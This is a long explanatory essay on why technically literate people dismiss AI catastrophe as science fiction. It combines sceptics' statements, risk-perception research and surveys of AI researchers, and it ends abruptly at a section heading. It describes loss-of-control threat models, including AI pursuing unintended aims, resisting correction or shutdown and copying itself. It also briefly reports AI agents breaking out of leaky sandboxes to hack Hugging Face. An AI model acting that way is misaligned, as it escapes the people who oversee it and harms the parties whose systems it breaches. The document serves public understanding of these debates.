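# Why technically literate people dismiss AI catastrophe as science fiction

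## What does it mean to call AI catastrophe science fiction?

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) kills very large numbers of people or permanently takes control from humanity. The most extreme form would be human extinction. Risks of extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In their 2016 MIT Technology Review article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a sceptical colleague, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell noted that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had all raised it. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

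People with the same technical training can disagree about whether AI catastrophe is science fiction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the technology. In The Korea Times' interview *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio asked for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. LeCun says that an AI takeover is science fiction. That phrase can stand for several different claims, and a person may hold one without the others.

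### What the catastrophe is supposed to be

AI catastrophe could happen in two main ways. The first is loss of control, in which people build AI systems more capable than themselves, the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The second is mass harm by people who use AI, for instance to make a biological weapon. Neither requires a machine that hates anyone. Dafoe and Russell locate the danger in deploying an optimising process that is more intelligent than the humans who set its objectives, when its behaviour is hard to predict and may be impossible to undo. They say explicitly that the danger need not come from a malevolent consciousness.

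Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and to be made safe, described the first route in September 2026. He said that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and added, "Most people could die" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

By then, European legislators had put both routes into one paragraph of the EU's AI Act. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, that paragraph covers lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control and models that copy themselves. The sceptics in this section use "science fiction" to describe loss of control. Most readily accept that people will do harm with AI, though few have catastrophic harm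 in mind.

### Who the technical audience is

"Technical audience" here means people trained in computing, mathematics, engineering or science. It includes university AI researchers, engineers who build products with AI, AI safety specialists, and physicists or civil engineers who only read about AI. It also includes the staff of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models.

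These groups disagree, so an average over all of them can mislead. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean was 3.13, close to neutral, but safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Yet the industry group most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, so calling the risks overstated did not mean thinking they deserved no attention. These numbers are rough because only one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and the safety group had only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

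Staff of frontier AI companies are harder to classify. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the public then discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, thinks this belief comes from the companies' social world. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that he does not see the concern among researchers, only among young company staff, many of whom "aren't really engineers". Jordan offered no figures. Field's finding that the more worried experts were less likely to work in engineering roles fits his account, but Hinton and Bengio do not fit it at all.

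### Four claims under one name

In its strongest sense, calling AI catastrophe "science fiction" means that it cannot happen. Jensen Huang, an engineer who heads the chip maker Nvidia, came close to this in September 2026 when he said "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by a factor for the strength of the evidence, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held the probability to be zero. Huang probably meant that the chance is too small to bother with, which is a different claim and needs a different defence.

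Someone else may mean only that the catastrophe is too far off. Andrew Ng, who helped to start the Google Brain research team, gave this claim its best-known form in 2015, when he compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In a written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The comparison allows that Mars might one day be crowded, so it is a claim about timing and could stop being true.

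A third claim is that nobody has given a scientific reason to believe in the catastrophe, whether or not it could happen. Ng now makes this claim, telling Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Jordan applied the same standard to Hinton's argument. As Jordan describes it, Hinton expects to copy the workings of the brain in silicon, multiply the copies and pool what they learn until the result is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Jordan said that "none of the steps in this argument is credible" and placed the whole of it "in the land of science fiction".

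Finally, the complaint may be that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) wrote on 10 September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) summarises similar remarks that the linguist Emily Bender made at the start of the year. Bender argued that the AI in science fiction shares little with current tools and that the immediate risks matter more. This is a judgement about priorities, so a person could give catastrophe a 5% chance and still think that newspapers and legislators should spend their time on something else, although at that probability they would need to justify this view.

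Different evidence bears on each of these claims. Faster progress weakens the claim that catastrophe is far off, but it doesn't affect the complaint that the subject draws attention from other problems. An AI system that escapes its controls bears on the claim that the risk lacks evidence, if people agree on what happened. Speakers seldom distinguish the claims, and the three best-known sceptics have moved among them over the past decade.

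### Ng, Etzioni and LeCun from 2015 to 2026

Ng made his Mars remark in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, where he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology". He saw no "realistic path" from his own work to the scenarios that worried Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In a talk reported by Stanford GSB (2017), he repeated the comparison, guessed that sentient AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and complained that hype about evil AI was covering up job losses. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was about one in 10 million, and that large companies were stoking fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers.

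By December 2025 the emphasis had shifted from how far off the danger was to the evidence for it and the motives of the people warning about it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in The Batch, Ng described takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction" and pointed to companies that gain from fear. He repeated the charge of self-interest in September 2026, about the publicity that followed Coxon's resignation. Constantin, whose outlet had looked into that wave of posts, reported that people had imitated one another and had not coordinated. The charge may still be true of particular executives, but Huang, who sells the chips, has a motive too, and a speaker's motive is weak evidence about whether the speaker is right.

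Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected in 2015 that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). In other words, a system can be intelligent without acting on its own. In 2016 he published an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", based on his poll asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty fellows replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected superintelligence within a decade, 7.5% expected it within 25 years, 67.5% thought it would take longer, and 25% thought it would never come.

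Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had not asked experts whether they saw a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same data would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They were plainly right that Etzioni had presented his colleagues' belief that superintelligence was distant as evidence that they thought it harmless. In November 2016 Etzioni replied that he too wanted to judge the risk by data, and that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

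In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Etzioni debated the episode with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor he calls a "doomer", and they disagreed over whether it was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, according to the summary of Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*. In 2015 Etzioni found autonomy missing from the argument, and how much autonomy to allow is now a practical question.

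LeCun's position has changed least. In June 2023, when he was at Meta, he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as quoted in Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). In May 2026, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and worried about their effect on teenagers. By October he was running his own company, AMI Labs, and told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applied his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but he was talking about that summer's incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and said that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". An OpenAI safety researcher had made much the same diagnosis that week, naming weak security as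 a main reason why AI may do great harm. LeCun is calm because engineers can fix the problem, while the safety researcher is alarmed, presumably because the companies have yet to do so.

LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI conquest of the world is only science fiction, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that because AI improves gradually in many fields, a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and dominate mankind. The first reason applies only to today's AI, and the second rules out a sudden takeover but not a slow one. He also said that current AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and the agents used software skills to break into Hugging Face.

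### A category before a probability

Less prominent researchers use the phrase too. University College London (UCL) asked several thousand AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and Karanam published some of the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* around October 2025. One respondent worried about people who deploy much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about rogue AI in a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" (the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films). Another complained that people see AI as an evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", when they should understand it roughly as they understand a washing machine.

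Neither answer includes an estimate of probability. Calling a claim "science fiction" assigns it to a genre before anyone has asked how likely it is. Ng's one in 10 million is easier to argue with because evidence can change it. Evidence that was a thousand times more probable in a world heading for extinction than in one that was not would raise his figure to about one in 10,000. A genre label has no probability to update. Jordan used the label to judge where the topic belongs. When Cerf suggested that he found superintelligence absurd, Jordan replied, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term." He was content for people to discuss it as such behind the scenes, but thought it "very, very harmful" as the dominant subject.

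Some people who use the phrase have thought the question through. Jordan and LeCun both give reasons, and for them the phrase may simply be a short way to report a conclusion, though a listener who hears only the phrase doesn't learn the reasons. Dafoe and Russell offered a warning from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of energy from atoms "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can wrongly dismiss a possibility in their own field, but not that such dismissals are usually wrong, since few people keep a record of the ones that proved correct.

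Some technical people may classify AI catastrophe as science fiction before they consider its probability, if they ever consider it. If so, the reasons they give will not fully explain their dismissal. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to hazards before calculating the risk, and which features make a hazard seem grave or silly. These findings may help explain why people who are used to working with numbers so readily call AI catastrophe science fiction, though they cannot establish whether the catastrophe is likely.

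The way people used the phrase was changing during 2026. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, who put the odds of extinction above zero and recommended Hollywood's apocalyptic films as cautionary tales. On 8 October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a poll, described the risk that powerful models could evade human control and hurt humanity as "once the stuff of science fiction". Speaking in Seoul four days later, LeCun still regarded that risk as science fiction.

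## What makes a hazard feel dangerous?

Car crashes kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon set out to explain mismatches like this. They asked people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then looked for the few dimensions that summarised the ratings, an approach called the psychometric paradigm.

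This research began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 used accident and benefit statistics to estimate acceptable levels of risk. Starr concluded that the public tolerates risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. His method assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance by trial and error. The psychologists doubted this, so they asked people directly what levels of risk they found acceptable.

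### Nine scales and two dimensions

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to 76 members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. The list included vaccinations, bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the benefits to society, and others judged the risk of dying. Those judging risk ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky.

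Everyone then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. They judged whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and whether skill or care can prevent the harm. They also judged whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

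Averaging across people left a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns. The columns overlapped a good deal, because hazards that people called voluntary also tended to be called controllable and well known. Factor analysis combines overlapping columns into fewer numbers. If a clothes shop recorded its customers' height, arm length and shoe size, for example, it could replace all three with a single number for "size" and lose little information, because they rise and fall together. In factor analysis, the researcher computes the weighted sum of the columns that keeps as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that keeps as much as possible of what remains. A column's loading is its correlation with a weighted sum. The researcher then chooses a name for each sum by looking at which columns load heavily on it.

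In a 1978 study, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in how people rated hazards on nine characteristics. Researchers later settled on the names "dread risk" and "unknown risk", which Paul Slovic used in his 1987 *Science* article, *Perception of risk*. A hazard is high on dread risk if it seems catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and imposed on people, and if it provokes a gut reaction. It is high on unknown risk if it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood.

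In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used a longer list of hazards and 18 qualities to map hazards on these two dimensions, how dreaded and how unknown they were. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology were high on both. Microwave ovens and antibiotics were unknown but not dreaded, while nerve gas and dams were dreaded but known. Bicycles, cars and power mowers were low on both. Dread mattered most to lay people. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the greater the risk they saw and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

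### From ratings to perceived risk

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 hazards and almost the same wording. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped eight who failed attention checks. Of the remaining 75, 33 judged risk and 42 judged benefit, and all rated the nine qualities. The hazards ranked in nearly the same order as in 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation (84%).

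With the published averages and loadings, we can calculate the predicted risk of nuclear power and bicycles from their ratings. These are their average ratings, where a higher number means more of the quality named.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Bicycles | Average of 30 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 1.82 | 2.85 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 3.14 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.22 | 2.99 |
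| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.40 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 5.42 | 4.32 |
| Old | 3.73 | 6.42 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophic | 5.97 | 2.33 | 3.19 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 1.61 | 2.84 |
| Fatal | 5.71 | 3.42 | 4.16 |

The calculation first converts each rating to its distance from the average hazard in standard deviations, which measure how widely the hazards spread on that scale. Nuclear power's score for "dreaded" is 2.44 points above average and the standard deviation is 0.92, so its distance is about 2.7. The calculation then multiplies each of the nine distances by its scale's loading. The heavy loadings for the dread dimension are 0.90 for "dreaded", −0.88 for "controllable" and 0.85 for "catastrophic". The sum of the nine products, divided by a constant that sets the units, is the hazard's position on that dimension. An average hazard is at zero. Nuclear power scores about 5.3 on dread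 and 1.5 on unknown risk, and bicycles score about −2.5 and −1.3.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also fitted an equation that links the positions to the risk scores:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unknown

This gives about 51 for nuclear power and 30 for bicycles. The participants' averages were 64 and 20, so the equation ranks the two correctly but understates the gap between them. Across all 30 hazards, it accounts for about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk.

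The minus sign means that, with dread held constant, a more unknown hazard seemed *less* risky, contrary to the common claim that new and mysterious technologies frighten the public. Nuclear power's unfamiliarity lowers its score by about seven points. The result is not clear-cut, because in another equation, which used the nine scales separately, newness went with higher perceived risk and ignorance among the people exposed went with lower perceived risk. It is still a reason not to assume that AI must seem dangerous because it is new.

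Some results did change between the two studies. The share of hazards that participants thought should be safer fell from half in 1978 to about a quarter in 2013. Nuclear power, previously an outlier on unknown risk, ranked only tenth of 30, while vaccinations and school football rose on both unknown risk and dread. Dread accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%. People's sense that a risk was imposed on them or beyond their control was associated mainly with unknown risk in 1978, but more with dread in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that wider knowledge and 24-hour news may explain the changes, but they could not test this, and neither sample was large enough for a precise comparison.

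In 1978, participants tended to want the largest safety improvements for the hazards they rated riskiest, but in 2013 this correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Participants in 2013 gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average considered the current level of risk acceptable. They gave motor vehicles a score of 50 but wanted them to be roughly five to eight times safer.

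AI catastrophe, as its proponents describe it, would kill on the largest possible scale, be imposed on everyone, and be beyond anyone's control. That puts it at the far end of the dread dimension, so the psychometric account predicts alarm and doesn't easily explain dismissal. Perhaps the sceptics are rating a different hazard. Someone who hears "AI" and thinks of a program that drafts emails is rating a familiar tool, which would fall near power mowers on the map.

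### Control, choice and accidents

Across the 30 hazards in the older data, Slovic and colleagues found almost no correlation between perceived risk and either voluntariness (−0.05) or controllability (−0.07). Smoking and motorcycling are voluntary, and people still think them dangerous. Starr's factor of 1,000 suggests that people see much less risk in what they choose and control, but Starr was measuring what people tolerate, and someone can tolerate a risk without thinking it small.

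In the 2013 data, control loaded strongly on dread, and dread raised perceived risk, so a lack of control should make a hazard seem worse. But in the regression on all nine scales, each extra point of *controllability* went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber connect this to the high scores of handguns, smoking, fire fighting and police work, which people typically take on knowingly. The number is weak evidence, because nine overlapping predictors fitted to only 30 hazards can easily produce coefficients with unexpected signs. Voluntariness and controllability, for example, had a correlation of 0.80 in absolute value.

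As common sense suggests, people who think a hazard is more controllable sometimes rate it as less risky than others rate the same hazard. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) asked Turkish army helicopter pilots to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. For each step up a seven-point scale of perceived control, pilots rated lightning strikes about 10 points less risky and bird collisions 6 points less risky. Perceived control did not help predict the ratings for most of the other incidents, so it seems to matter only for some hazards.

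When LeCun called the incidents of summer 2026 "totally preventable", he was making a claim about control. Whether an accident alarms people depends partly on what they think it reveals about control, and there is some direct evidence for this. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. Some were deadly but gave no new information, such as a bus skidding on ice and killing 27 people. Others killed few but suggested that a safety system had failed and might fail again, such as a partial reactor meltdown that killed one person, or faulty steering in a new car model that killed three. Participants attributed more suffering to accidents that killed more people. But they expected to worry more, and wanted more effort put into preventing a repeat, when an accident gave more information, and the death toll made no difference to either.

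In a further study, 78 students rated how far a small accident with each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated at 0.92 with a combination of dread and unknown risk. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant fits the pattern, since it killed nobody at the time but transformed the industry. People who accept the same account of the break-in at Hugging Face may still interpret it differently. It resembles the skidding bus to someone who sees a badly built sandbox, and the faulty steering to someone who sees a general failure to contain capable agents.

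### Good feelings and low risks

Slovic and several co-authors later proposed that people's judgments of risk depend largely on a vaguer feeling than dread, an overall sense that something is good or bad. They called relying on this sense to judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing the affect heuristic. It would explain why, as Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994, people who think a technology highly beneficial tend to think its risk low, and why the strength of this link depends on how favourably they feel about the technology as a whole.

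Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested this in two experiments in 2000. In one, they made some participants judge risks and benefits under time pressure, which should make people rely more on feeling because they have less chance to weigh reasons. As predicted, the inverse link between risk and benefit became stronger. In the other experiment, participants read about only the risk or only the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Learning that the benefits were high tended to lower the perceived risk, and learning that the risk was high tended to lower the perceived benefit. People who judged the two separately would have no reason to change one rating after reading about the other. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment about two decades later with larger samples and found the same inverse relation, although information that the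 benefits were low did not raise the perceived risk.

The experiments show that information about a technology's benefits changes judgements of its risks, and vice versa, but not that every such change is a mistake. A reader may reasonably suppose that a very beneficial technology has attracted careful engineering and regulation, and so judge it less risky. The results under time pressure are better evidence that feeling drives these judgements, because people have less time to reason this way.

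The older surveys don't necessarily contradict the affect heuristic, which concerns how one person judges both risk and benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across 30 hazards, but one group of people rated the risks and another rated the benefits. People also differ in how they relate the two. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann, who sorted respondents by their pattern of answers. One group saw high benefit where it saw low risk, as the heuristic predicts. Another saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and others as low on both counts. Two more groups attended mainly to benefits or mainly to risks. If engineers differ in the same way, enthusiasm for AI will go with calm about its dangers in some of them and with worry in others, and Hinton and Bengio, who built much of the technology, are plainly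 not among the calm.

More recent work suggests that the original nine scales miss part of what makes a hazard feel dangerous. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. They predicted the average risk ratings from the nine scales and from the words that come to people's minds when they are given a cue. The word associations alone accounted for 74.9% of the variation, the nine scales for 81.8%, and the two together for 91.0%. Part of what the scales missed had to do with emotion and how common a word is. The first thing that comes to mind when someone hears "AI takeover" may therefore be a good predictor of how risky it will seem, at least on average.

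### What averages hide

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, attacked the whole approach over the qualification "on average." In *Risk Perception* (1998), he reviewed research on nuclear waste and concluded that most theories explain perceived risk only to a low or modest degree, and its acceptability even less. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he added that novelty carries little weight and that researchers had measured dread badly. He also argued that the many successful replications prove little because nearly all of them use the same misleading method.

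The main problem is that researchers average the answers before they test the model. Suppose four people rate the risk of three hazards, and everyone agrees the hazards score 2, 4 and 6 for dread.

| | Low dread (2) | Medium dread (4) | High dread (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Person B | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Person C | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Person D | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Average risk | 4 | 5 | 6 |

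The averages rise in a straight line with dread, so dread explains 100% of the variation in them, but it explains only about 12% of the variation in the twelve individual ratings. Only Person A's ratings rise steadily with dread, and Person B rates the most dreaded hazard as the safest. Averaging cancels these disagreements and leaves the small tendency the four people share. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would think dread determines how people judge risk.

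Slovic and colleagues had checked for this problem in their own data from 95 lay people. When they averaged the ratings for each of 30 hazards, dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.68. When they compared people's ratings of a single hazard, the correlation was 0.19 on average, and 0.24 for nuclear power. The correlations of 0.68 and 0.19 correspond to about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards and about 4% of the variation between people.

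The paradigm can be defended. Single ratings contain careless errors that averaging removes, people use number scales differently, and a group that agrees about a hazard cannot show any correlation within it. In 1982, Gardner and colleagues addressed the last problem by surveying 367 people who were likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relations between perceived risk and the rated qualities as the averaged studies had. So the theory applies to individuals, but much more weakly than the famous maps suggest.

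The newer and larger study does not settle the dispute, because its 81.8% figure also describes averages. Hussain and colleagues also found that the map may be too neat. One dimension, close to dread, explained most of the variation in their ratings, and the second explained only slightly more than several others did. Newness and ignorance should have formed a separate dimension, but they were about as closely related to the main one.

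Another weakness is that participants can rate only the qualities a researcher thinks to ask about. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argued that the standard list omits an important one, the sense that a technology tampers with nature. Questionnaires can also suggest concerns that people do not have. When Earle and Lindell asked open questions about hazardous factories, nobody mentioned future generations, a concern that had seemed important when questionnaires listed it. This finding is relevant to warnings about extinction, because much of the harm would be that future generations never exist.

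Dread and unknown risk explain fairly well why the average person fears nuclear power more than bicycles, but much less well why two people with the same training reach opposite conclusions about the same hazard, as happens with AI.

### Do experts judge risk differently?

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how three lay groups and a group of risk experts rated 30 hazards. The students and the members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them twenty-second. The experts' ratings followed estimates of annual deaths so closely that the researchers thought the experts simply meant annual deaths by "risk". Lay ratings followed the death figures only moderately, and depended more on dread, on how likely an accident was to be fatal, and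 on how many people might die in a disastrous year.

For nuclear power, that last consideration was decisive. Almost 40% of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the coming year were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. The lay respondents may have been badly wrong about the numbers, but they were considering the possibility of a disaster, which the death toll of an average year leaves out. An expert who equates risk with annual deaths would have to rate any catastrophe that has never occurred as low-risk.

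*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the lay people in sex, age, education and other traits known to affect risk ratings. A gap between male engineers and a mixed sample of the public might be due as much to sex as to profession. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reported that only one earlier study had checked how well experts estimate the size of risks, and it had used only 15 experts. The 2002 paper compared insurance underwriters with students and found that both groups were quite good at ordering lethal events by likelihood, with the underwriters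 modestly better.

Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy, so sex, culture and schooling could not explain a difference. Age still could, since the trainees were about 23 and the pilots about 34. The pilots gave significantly lower risk ratings to five of the 13 incidents and did not differ reliably on the other eight. Their ratings also agreed better with how often the incidents really happened, with an average correlation of 0.29 against −0.04 for the trainees. This advantage was real but small. The pilots also considered severity, since among equally common incidents they gave higher ratings to those more likely to injure or kill. Three of the five incidents they rated lower than the trainees did (electrical failures, lightning strikes and collisions with birds) had a recorded frequency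 of zero.

Rowe and Wright were right that the early comparisons were too weak to support the claim based on them, but the pilots' results show that a modest difference can remain in a fairer test. The pilots also had unusually good conditions for learning, since investigators report on every accident and the pilots discuss the findings. Bolger and Wright argued in 1994 that experts are likely to judge well only when the task resembles their daily work and they get usable feedback on past judgements. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of past catastrophes to learn from.

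Sjöberg thinks that experts see most risks much as the public does, and judge only the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a summary from a European project on disasters, gives an example from a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg. Specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as high as the public did. Because radon also emits radiation, the specialists' knowledge of radiation can't fully explain their low ratings of nuclear technology. They may have known how good the safeguards at nuclear plants were, or they may have been reluctant to think badly of their own industry. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

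## How many AI researchers expect a catastrophe, and how many dismiss it?

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys about AI catastrophe neither expect one nor rule it out. In 2022, about one in eleven gave at least even odds to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI one day outperformed people at every task, while a quarter gave it no chance. Among well-known figures, Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

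Dismissal is therefore common among AI researchers, but it is not the majority view, at least among those who reply to surveys. Most people who receive these surveys don't reply, which seriously limits what the results show about the field as a whole. The results also depend on how the questions are worded, and teams that asked different questions have drawn conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

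### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran nearly the same survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the third added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey. In October 2023 the researchers wrote to 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A peer-reviewed paper with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) also covers the 738 replies from the summer of 2022.

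Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

In every round, the median probability given for the worst outcome was 5%, so at least half the respondents put it at 5% or higher. People often misread this figure, and Grace (2023) points out in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that it does not mean 5% of researchers expect extinction.

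The answers also varied widely around the median. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it 0%. The share who gave it 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. On average, the 2022 respondents put 50% on the two good outcomes combined, 18% on a neutral one, 17% on a bad one and 14% on the worst.

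By this measure, respondents were less worried in 2023. The mean probability they gave the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The venues added to the survey do not seem to explain the change, since NeurIPS and ICML authors gave similar answers to everyone else. Still, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

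The surveys' closest measure of how many people dismiss the risk is the 25% who answered zero in 2022. The published figures for 2023 give only an upper limit. That year 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so at most 36% gave the worst outcome none. Some zeros will be rounded, because someone who has to make five boxes add up to 100 may well write 0 for a chance of half a percent, and Ng's one in 10 million would become 0. The zeros therefore include both people who think catastrophe is impossible and people who think it is too unlikely to bother with.

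Researchers who take the risk seriously can still dismiss other people's fears. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Since 58% of the full sample gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, at least roughly one in eight researchers must hold both opinions.

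### How much the wording matters

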